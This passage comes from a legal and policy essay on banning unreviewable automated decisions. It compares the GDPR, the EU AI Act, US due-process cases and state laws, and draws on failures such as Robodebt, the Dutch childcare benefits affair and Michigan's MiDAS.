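The other ban covers AI assessments of the risk that a person will commit a crime, if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Here "solely" refers to the evidence, whereas in Article 22 it refers to the absence of a human. So a prediction based only on a man's age, address and debts is unlawful even if a detective carefully reviews it. But the police may use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linking him to a crime.

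### California's law on dismissals

California has adopted a prohibition for one kind of decision. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) recounts that Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025. He signed its successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) describes it as the first US law of its kind.

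According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must also receive a written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision, with contact details for someone who can provide more information.

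The reviewer may consult personnel files, witnesses or the employee's work, but may instead corroborate the output using the same data the software used. Rechecking that data could expose a faulty calculation, but it would do little to help a warehouse worker whose scanner had recorded a colleague's errors under her name, because the reviewer would see the same false records.

The act does not define "solely" or "primarily". Once the state shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which must show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This resembles the Amsterdam court's approach in the Uber case. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation. A union can waive the act in a collective agreement that offers protection from algorithmic management.

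Legislators narrowed the bill as they revised it. Earlier versions covered "workers" and the "deactivation" of their accounts, and one would have let workers sue for damages (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). The final prohibition covers the discipline and termination of employees, but not hiring, pay or shifts. App drivers whom companies treat as independent contractors may therefore get no protection, although the Dutch rulings concerned such drivers. Only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the prohibition.

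### Five cases at the boundary

The table shows where five decisions fall under each boundary, assuming software makes each one without human influence. The German column is based on the principle of section 35a, even where a separate German statute governs the matter.

| Decision | Effect test (GDPR) | EU list (Annex III) | Colorado's list | Kind of judgment (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-camera fine | Inside | Outside | Outside | Software may decide if the amount is fixed |
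| Automatic tax assessment | Inside | Outside | Outside | Software may decide if it only applies fixed rules |
| Automatic approval of a benefit or loan | Inside | Inside if AI assesses the applicant | Inside, but with no right to an explanation or review | Software may approve a benefit if officials have no discretion; loans are outside |
| Targeted job advertisement | Usually outside | Inside | Outside | Outside |
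| Fraud flag that triggers an investigation | Disputed | Depends on the field | Outside | Outside |

One weakness of the lists is that both include a private loan but omit the speeding fine, which is a state penalty. The effect test covers the fine but arguably goes too far, since it puts a €30 penalty for a measured speed in the same class as the loss of a home. EU countries can soften this result by passing laws that authorise automatic fines.

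German tax law suggests a better way to deal with routine cases. Tax offices may issue an assessment automatically unless there is reason for an official to examine the case. A taxpayer can trigger this examination by writing in a free-text field on the return that the figures need explaining. The tax authorities' software must also select some returns at random for officials to check. Whether a human is involved can thus depend on the individual case, and people can bring one in before the decision takes effect.

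Annex III expressly includes AI that places targeted job advertisements, whereas Colorado's list excludes all advertising. Suppose that software advertises a well-paid engineering vacancy to 50,000 men and hardly any women. A woman who didn't receive the advertisement can't show that she lost a job, and she will probably never learn that the vacancy existed. An effect test applied to one person at a time is badly suited to this kind of harm, which is a good reason to list targeted job advertising. Even then, regular checks of who sees the advertisements would help more than a right to contest the decision.

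A fraud flag may have no legal effect of its own. If an investigator examines the case with an open mind and finds nothing, the person may never notice. But the effect is serious if the office suspends payments during the investigation, or if investigators nearly always confirm the flag, as banks nearly always followed the score in SCHUFA. In a 2020 case about SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag possible benefit and tax fraud, the District Court of The Hague found that a flag significantly affected a person's private life even without direct legal consequences. The court left open whether this met the test in Article 22, but held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

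The lists treat fraud unevenly. Annex III excludes financial fraud detection from its entry on creditworthiness but not from its entry on public benefits, which could cover a fraud flag that an office uses to assess eligibility. Colorado exempts activities related to fraud prevention technology, so a company might shield an automatic refusal by calling it a fraud control.

### Policing, migration and national security

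The protections are often weakest where the state has the most power over a person. The GDPR does not apply to national security, and police use of personal data falls under the companion directive. That directive prohibits only automated decisions with an adverse legal or significant effect, and a national law can authorise even those if it gives the person at least the right to human intervention. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its list of high-risk uses includes police and migration uses, such as assessing asylum applications, but authorities register those systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

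The American rules have comparable gaps. The federal memorandum on high-impact AI does not cover national security systems, and Colorado's domains do not include policing or immigration. California's dismissal law exempts the use of a system to the extent that an employer reasonably needs it to comply with federal rules or contracts on aircraft development, defence, space or national security.

Secrecy is the usual justification for unreviewable automated decisions in policing and border control. A suspect who learns why software flagged him may destroy evidence, and a published description of a border-risk model would help smugglers avoid meeting its criteria. These are reasons to delay or limit what officials tell the person, but not to prevent a human with security clearance from making the decision or a judge from reviewing it in private. Speed is a better argument for some uses, such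 as an automatic alert at a border gate, but an officer can still decide what to do with the traveller.

### Banning only adverse decisions

Most complaints about automated decision-making come from people who were refused something, so a legislator could ban only adverse automated decisions. Software could then approve routine applications in seconds and pass the rest to an official. The EU designed its travel authorisation system, ETIAS, this way. The system issues an authorisation automatically if its checks find no problems, and only national officials can refuse one.

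A rule that covers only adverse decisions has clear advantages over Article 22, which on its face treats an automatic approval much like a refusal. Someone who gets everything she asked for rarely wants the decision explained or reversed, and officials who no longer read the easy cases have more time for the difficult ones. The narrower rule would also remove much of the burden that critics of a ban complain about.

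Many decisions are favourable only in part or only to some people. A tenant who applies for €500 may be approved for only €420. When an employer shortlists applicants for job interviews, some are accepted and the rest are rejected. Colorado's definition of an adverse outcome covers some of these cases, because it includes a material reduction and terms materially worse than those offered to people in a similar situation. An automatic approval can also harm the recipient if it rests on wrong data and the office later demands the money back.

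Fast approval may also disadvantage people the software does not approve. Suppose two groups of 500 equally deserving people apply for a benefit. The software approves 400 people in one group and 300 in the other, and officials then grant half of the remaining applications in each. The groups end up with 450 and 400 approvals, although the software refused nobody. Knowing that the software did not approve an application may also make officials more suspicious of the applicant.

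A ban covering only adverse decisions would still be sensible for benefits and loans, provided it counted partial grants and long delays as adverse and the agency compared approval rates between groups. It would not work for competitive decisions such as hiring and university admissions, where giving a place to one applicant denies it to another.

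## What makes a decision reviewable

Review consists of several steps, and one missing step can make the others useless. An office can therefore have an appeals board, a complaints form and a telephone line and still make unreviewable decisions. Anyone who wants to ban unreviewable automated decisions has to say which steps an organisation must provide.

### The parts of a review

People need to be told that a decision has been made and that software made it. A tenant whose housing benefit falls by €80 may do nothing because she assumes the rules have changed. If she thinks a clerk made the decision, she may write about her difficult circumstances when the cause was a mistaken match between two databases.

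She also needs reasons specific to her case. "Your income exceeds the limit" applies to everyone whose payment the software stopped, and it gives her little to answer. If the letter mentions wages of €1,900 from a bakery in March, she can reply that she has never worked in a bakery.

She also needs access to the data behind the decision. Without the payroll record, she can deny having worked at the bakery, but she can't point out that the record lists another woman's address. An office can also fail her by sending a printout of 300 entries without telling her which ones affected the decision.

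The reviewer must have authority to change the result, which the telephone staff in the tenant's case lacked. The reviewer must also look beyond the records the software used.

The remaining parts, suspension and a deadline, concern time. Suspending the decision protects the tenant from eviction while she waits. It also gives the office a reason to hurry, because payments continue until it answers. If payments have stopped, the office saves money every week it delays. However, suspension also gives people with hopeless cases a reason to appeal, and those who lose may owe months of benefit they have already spent. Suspension doesn't help someone who was refused something she never had, such as a first loan, so she depends on the deadline. Article 22 of the GDPR does not require suspension.

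Fewer people remain at each step between an error and its correction. Suppose software wrongly stops 100 tenants' payments. Eighty tenants find out that software was responsible, 40 of them can work out what went wrong, 20 appeal and 15 win. The board has decided 75% of the appeals correctly, yet 85 of the 100 errors remain. The office may take the small number of appeals as evidence that its software is accurate.

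### Secret, inexplicable or impractical

Some decisions are unreviewable because someone who knows how the software reached its result refuses to disclose it, as SCHUFA did with the weights in its score. A judge can remove this obstacle by ordering disclosure, if necessary only to the court.

Disclosure helps much less when nobody can explain the method. A large machine-learning model may combine thousands of variables in ways that even its developers can't explain, so having all the code would do little to help a judge understand a decision. The organisation can switch to a simpler model, or it can have an official decide disputed cases afresh from the evidence. A fresh decision works well for housing benefit, where the official can apply the income limit herself, but badly for predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, because nobody can check the official's estimate or the software's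 for years.

A decision can also be impractical to appeal even when the method behind it is public and simple. The tenant could read the income limit in the regulations and still have no remedy if an appeal cost €300, took two years or required a lawyer she couldn't afford. More transparency would not help her. The office would need to hire more staff or lower its fees, and she might need legal aid.

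In a related distinction, the sociologist Jenna Burrell in 2016 separated three sources of opacity, which were deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical training, and the complexity of machine learning. Lack of training matters less for an appeal than for understanding the software, since a tenant who knows which wages the office counted doesn't need to read code.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

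In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about the secrecy of an automated credit assessment. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman identified as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency sued, claiming a trade secret. According to the Court's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had told CK little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. Yet the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

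An Austrian federal court ruled against the agency in October 2019. But Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told CK enough. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to solely automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

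The Court held that a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the software used, and complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining. The Court reasoned that the right exists to let people state their view and contest the decision, and that they can't do either properly without knowing the reasons.

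An expert in Vienna had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the calculation. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

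The Court suggested that the judges in Vienna might accept information about how much the result would have changed with different data. CK might learn, for example, that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If the date on record was wrong, she could correct it. But she still wouldn't know whether length of residence predicts unpaid bills, which she would need to know to challenge the method itself.

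An organisation that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

Secrecy is therefore no longer a complete defence in the EU, although CK may have to trust a judge's reading of documents she can't see. The judgment also puts pressure on organisations whose models nobody can explain, because they must still give an explanation. It did much less to reduce delay. The Court ruled more than five years after the Austrian judgment in CK's favour, and few people would pursue a case over a €10 telephone contract for that long.

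### Article 86 of the AI Act

CK's right to an explanation depended on the decision being solely automated. A lender could try to avoid it by having a clerk genuinely consider each file, even if the clerk gave a score great weight. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly closes this gap. It applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

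The person can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, even if a human was involved. But Article 86 only entitles the person to an explanation. It doesn't provide a reviewer, suspend the decision or set a deadline for changing it. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR would still govern a case like CK's.

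The 2026 amendments to the AI Act left some doubt about when Article 86 applies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the obligations for Annex III systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* reports that the Commission's original proposal applied the delay to Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading, people have had the right it grants since August 2026.

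A company could reply that Chapter III also contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so until those rules apply, there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. Both readings are plausible, and anyone who relies on the article before 2 December 2027 will probably face a dispute.

Even on the more generous reading, few people will know to ask for reasons. Under the proposal, the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system on them would also follow the later timetable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2025). For now, the AI Act may therefore give people a right to reasons without the notice they need to use it.

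### Fines for unexplained refusals

Most enforcement still happens under the GDPR. People can complain to a data protection authority, which can demand documents and order an organisation to change its practices. It can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights. Fines for unexplained refusals have been much smaller.

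In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against an unnamed financial company. Its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) explains that the company's software had rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit. When the customers asked why, the company did not give them adequate information. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures.

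The customers in Hamburg knew what to ask, but people in the Netherlands complained that companies had refused them credit or demanded large deposits without telling them that a credit score was the reason. The scores came from Experian, which had built its database partly from data it bought from telecom and energy companies, according to DLA Piper's *Dutch DPA fines Experian €2.7m for breaches of the GDPR* (2025). Many people did not know they were in it. DutchNews.nl's *Privacy watchdog hands €2.7 m fine to credit score firm Experian* (2025) reports that Experian admitted it had acted unlawfully and closed its Dutch credit rating service in January 2025. The Dutch data protection authority had fined Experian €2.7 million in December 2023 but confirmed the fine only in October 2025, after Experian objected (dates from Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority issued its decision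 maintaining EUR 2.7 million fine*, 2025).

An order can do more than a fine for the person who complained, although fines may deter other companies. In September 2025 the Austrian authority ruled that the credit agency KSV1870 had broken Article 22 with a score that led an energy supplier to reject a customer automatically. The authority restricted the agency's processing with immediate effect, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. Both companies also had to give the customer a comprehensible explanation, according to *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* by noyb, the privacy group that represented the customer. The ruling came about a year after the complaint.

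### The Council of Europe's convention

An international treaty would extend similar safeguards beyond the EU. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 14 requires states to ensure that people receive enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed", which covers decision support as well as solely automated decisions. States must also provide an effective way to complain to a competent authority, and Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards wherever AI significantly affects human rights.

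The convention leaves most of the details to national law. It mentions neither suspension nor a deadline, and it requires remedies only to the extent that a state's other international obligations require them. States may choose how to address private companies. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it imposes no duties on them regarding defence. Article 16 requires states to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but it does not name any such uses.

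The convention is also not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark*. The EU is not a member, so four more signatories must ratify it, at least three of them member states. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so ratification adds little for someone refused a loan in Paris.

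### Due process and an automated benefit cut

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". This protection generally does not apply to decisions by private lenders or employers. Courts developed the main rules in disputes about ordinary benefit offices, long before governments used machine learning.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York City had to hold a hearing before it stopped someone's welfare payments, because a family that qualifies for welfare may have nothing to live on while it waits for a later one. The city had been offering a full hearing only afterwards. The city also had to give notice with detailed reasons and let recipients present their case orally and question hostile witnesses. An impartial official had to base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and state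 the reasons. *Goldberg* thus required most of the parts of review, including suspending the decision until the review was done.

Six years later, the Court was less demanding in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after a state agency concluded from medical reports that he could work again. He had been able to reply in writing, but he would get an oral hearing only after the payments stopped. The Court weighed three factors:

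- the private interest at stake,
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the probable value of additional safeguards,
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, and the Court thought written medical evidence left less room for error than the disputes about honesty common in welfare cases. If Eldridge won later, he would receive the benefits he had missed.

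The tenant is closer to the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. She receives housing benefit because she is poor, and back payments won't help if she has already been evicted. It is also easy to reduce the risk of error, because she can tell the city at once whether the wages are hers. The three factors therefore support at least a letter naming the employer and a chance to reply before the benefit stops.

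Most of the cost comes from continuing the payments while people reply. Suppose an American city plans to stop 200 payments of $600 a month, ten of them by mistake. Sending the letters and reading the replies costs $15 a case, or $3,000. Paying everyone for another ten days costs about $40,000, of which $38,000 goes to people who aren't entitled to it, and the city may not recover it all. In return, the ten families whose payments would have been stopped by mistake keep their rent money. A court would probably still require the letter, and *Goldberg* suggests that a tenant who disputes the match should get a hearing before she loses the money.

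*Mathews* makes it difficult for people to get extra safeguards against mistakes by software that is usually accurate. The Court judged the risk of error across typical cases and did not want rare exceptions to determine the procedure. If a matching program is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the argument for extra safeguards is therefore weak, even if nearly all of its mistakes affect people with common names.

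### Secret formulas in Idaho, Houston and Wisconsin

American courts have since applied due process to formulas that people could not inspect. Idaho's Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes) gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for care at home. In July 2011 the state changed the formula for these budgets, and many fell. The notices gave the new amount but not the reason, according to Midpage's summary of the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*. ACLU of Idaho's *Class action complaint* (2019) alleges cuts of up to 42% and says that the state treated its methods as "secrets". The lead plaintiff was a 30-year-old man with an assessed functional age of 15 months, who could not have used an appeal form however clear the notice was.

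A federal court restored the earlier level of services while the case continued. The state argued that calculating a lower budget did not trigger a right to a hearing, but an appeals court upheld the order in 2015 (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015). In March 2016 the trial court decided most of the dispute (US District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2016). It held that the state was arbitrarily depriving participants of their property rights (quoted in ACLU of Idaho, *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*).

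Secrecy had hidden the formula's flaws, but publishing it would not have been enough to fix them. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told the ACLU that the formula gave arbitrary results for a large number of people and that the court ordered regular testing, regular updates and better data.

Idaho considered a replacement assessment tool, but its publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. In 2023 a judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, especially during appeals, violated due process, according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023).

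A similar problem arose in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district rated teachers with a program that used test results to estimate how much each had improved pupils' scores. The district aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers rated ineffective. The company behind the program kept its software secret, and the district didn't check the results itself. The teachers' expert was given limited access to the code but could not reproduce the scores. Mistakes were also hard to correct because recalculating one teacher's score could change those of others.

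The federal judge concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and let their procedural due process claim go to trial. He rejected their other constitutional claims. He did not think the company had to reveal its trade secrets, since the district could stop using secret scores to dismiss people. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

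In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk rating at sentencing even though the formula behind it was secret. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him as high-risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the rating because the program's developer would not disclose how it weighted the factors.

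The court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records behind the rating, and the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the rating. But the court barred judges from letting the rating determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. The report must also warn judges that the method is secret and that studies have raised concerns about how it treats minority offenders.

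The Houston and Wisconsin courts reached different results largely because the scores carried different weight in the decisions under review. The school district planned to dismiss most teachers with low scores, while the Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one factor among several. But that distinction depends on the sentencing judge's account of his own reasoning, which nobody can test. The warnings don't solve this problem, because a judge who knows that the method is secret still doesn't know how much to discount the rating. Loomis could correct a wrong arrest date, but he couldn't show that the software had given his arrests too much weight.

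## The case for and against banning unreviewable automated decisions

The courts in Idaho, Houston and Wisconsin ruled on particular formulas. A legislator who wants to ban every unreviewable automated decision about people's rights needs a more general argument. Supporters of a ban mostly rely on four arguments. First, software repeats its errors across thousands of cases, and only review exposes them. Second, the state owes people reasons and a hearing, even when it has decided correctly. Third, someone has to answer for the use of power. Fourth, rules and statistical patterns miss unusual cases.

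Some people use the same arguments to call for a stronger ban on all solely automated decisions about people's rights, including those a person can appeal. Whether the arguments support the stronger ban depends on their premises.

### One faulty rule and thousands of people

The argument from error at scale has three premises. First, software applies the same rule to every case, so a faulty program makes the same mistake in every file with the same feature, whereas careless clerks misread different files. Second, the office running the program often fails to notice the fault because its staff see only the records that the program uses. The office may also save money while the fault lasts. Third, the people affected usually know the facts that would reveal the fault, such as where they worked in March, but can use them only if someone with authority has to listen.

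The governments of Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan have each demanded money from tens of thousands of people on faulty grounds. Supporters of a ban cite all three cases, though automation, a bad rule and the lack of an appeal contributed to each in different proportions.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's payment depends on them. From 2015, the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by comparing these reports with yearly figures from the tax office. Information Age explains that the department divided the yearly total evenly across fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, went on benefits and truthfully reported no income for the other half. Her average was A$500 a fortnight, so she seemed to have concealed A$500 every time she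 claimed. If she couldn't find her payslips, which were sometimes years old, the department sent her a debt notice.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission into the scheme, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but a yearly average could not show who they were or how much they owed, so nobody can give an exact error rate.

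The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

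Averaging income without other evidence was just as unlawful when clerks did it by hand. Before 2015, officials sometimes averaged income, but they normally asked employers for records first. The new system dropped that step, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The false debts came from a rule that officials had chosen, and automation greatly increased the number of people who received them.

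People could also appeal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous first-tier tribunal decisions against averaging. But the department could accept a defeat, cancel that person's debt and continue using averaging for others. The tribunal did not routinely publish these decisions, so other people could not cite them.

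Robodebt therefore weakens the third premise. Review exposed the faulty rule well before the scheme ended, but nobody had to apply the result to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system to alert senior officials to significant tribunal decisions, and publication of the important ones. It also called for a clear path to review, published algorithms that independent experts could examine, and a body to audit automated decisions. It said staff should generally not collect a debt while someone is disputing it. It did not propose banning automated decisions.

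### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, as a share of their costs, and pay the rest themselves. For years the tax authority treated the benefit as all or nothing. If a parent had received €12,000 and could document only €1,500 of the €2,000 she had to contribute, she might have to repay the whole €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency.

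The software was used at an earlier stage. From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications and selected the riskiest for officials to check. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality as one of the indicators. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who checked a file did not learn why the model had selected it.

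Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000. About 300 parents in the best-known group lost their payments in 2014. The National Ombudsman criticised their treatment in 2017, but compensation began only at the end of 2019. A year later, a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

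An error rate is hard to state here because many of the demands were legally correct as long as the courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule. A ban on solely automated decisions would probably not have applied, since officials checked the selected files and demanded the money. A ban on unreviewable decisions, if it had also covered decision support, might have helped with some of the failures, such as parents waiting a very long time for answers to their objections and often being unable to see their complete files. But the courts applied the same rule to parents who did reach a judge. The affair is weak evidence for either ban, and much better evidence that legislators should let officials and judges reduce penalties that are disproportionate to the mistake.

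### MiDAS in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. It ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, and decided cases dating back to 2007. One of its methods resembled Robodebt's. The agency spread wages evenly over a quarter, so someone who had lost her job in May could appear to still be working in June.

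Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used, then recorded them as having committed fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. When the state re-examined determinations the computer had made, it found 93% of them wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). Staff had some involvement in a second group of about 28,000 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

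The error rate in the staff's group was half as high, but the staff may not be the reason, because nobody assigned the cases at random and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The staff had also used the same faulty rule of averaging wages, which accounted for 72% of the reversals in their group. Without those, the reversal rate would have been about 13%. A reversal also doesn't always show that the claimant was honest. After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging, the agency dropped any case that relied on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get.

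The smaller categories are better evidence for the third premise. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the agency already had the information in its files, but it had arrived after the decision. Together these make up about 1,550 cases in which the agency only had to hear from the claimant or read its own files to correct the decision.

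Grant Bauserman did appeal, as the Michigan Supreme Court recounted in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested in time through its website, and the appeals body sent the matter back to the agency. In June 2015, while the dispute was still open, the agency seized his tax refund. Suspending the decision would have prevented the seizure. The agency then reviewed the information he had submitted, declared its own decisions "null and void" in September, and later returned the money.

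Others had less chance to protest. In April 2016 Michigan's Auditor General found that the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17 (2016). In July 2022 the state Supreme Court let claimants seek damages from the state in a seven-year-old lawsuit that could cover as many as 40,000 people (Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek*, 2022). Later that year the state agreed to pay $20 million.

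MiDAS is the strongest of the three cases for a ban on unreviewable decisions. The averaging rule was wrong, automation removed the people who might have questioned it, and poor notices kept claimants from appealing. A ban on solely automated decisions would have applied to the fully automated cases. But it might have turned them into more cases like those in which staff took part, and the agency still had to reverse nearly half of those.

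### Whether people would decide better

The first premise compares a program's repeated error with clerks' scattered mistakes. Opponents of a ban reply that the clerks' mistakes may add up to more than the program's, because humans are inconsistent and some are prejudiced.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They studied about 750,000 defendants in New York City, where judges who set bail were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's charge, record and age. They could not observe whether jailed defendants would have returned to court. But courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and simulated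 jailing those the model rated riskiest, until the release rate matched that of the stricter judges. They could then compare how often the remaining defendants and those released by the stricter judges had missed court.

The judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. By the paper's estimates, the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. These gains did not require worse results for Black or Hispanic defendants.

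These figures come from a simulation, and no court let the model decide. Judges may also have had legitimate aims that the researchers did not measure, such as keeping a parent with her children. Even so, the estimated gains are large and count heavily against a ban on all solely automated decisions. They count less against a ban on unreviewable decisions, because a court could use the model and still let a defendant challenge the result.

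In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) argues that none of the usual arguments is enough to justify a right to have a person reconsider a machine's decision. One reason is that reviewers add their own errors. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply. In several studies, predictions of reoffending became less accurate when probation officers overrode the formula.

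Another reason is that the wrong people may appeal. Huq thinks wealth, education and social class are probably better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. His example, in Psyche, is wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved. Suppose the city stops 1,000 housing payments, 50 of them wrongly. Twenty of the 50 tenants appeal, and so do 200 of the other 950. If the reviewers decide 90% of the appeals correctly, they will correct 18 errors and make 20 new ones, raising the total from 50 to 52. If they decide 95% correctly, they will correct 19 and make ten, lowering the total to 41.

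The example shows that the outcome depends heavily on the reviewers. It also treats both kinds of error as equal, though a family that loses its home suffers far more than a city that pays one month too much. Huq points out that the comparison is harder in bail decisions, because a wrongly released defendant may commit a violent crime. His evidence on overrides comes mainly from predictions, where an official supplements a formula with a hunch. But whether a tenant worked at a bakery in March is a question about the past, which a reviewer can usually settle with a phone call.

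Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed data and must meet the usual industry standards. He thinks governments should audit the tool and fix its faults for everyone, which may help people more than correcting the cases of those who complain. He applies this to the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for housing assistance. One conscientious official discovered the mistake. Huq thinks the important question is whether the system was flawed, since every system makes some errors.

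Huq is right that the next applicant gains little when an official corrects only Taylor's file. But audits can fail too. Robodebt continued despite several inquiries by oversight agencies and its defeats in the tribunal. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help detect faults in a system, and each method seems to depend on the other. Auditors can use complaints to decide where to look, then extend a correction to people who never complained.

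Poor human decisions are also a weak reason to accept poor automated ones. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automating a decision changes it, because software tends to rely on quantifiable factors and leave out the rest. A model may predict missed court dates better than a judge does, but a judge also considers other things.

### Reasons and a hearing

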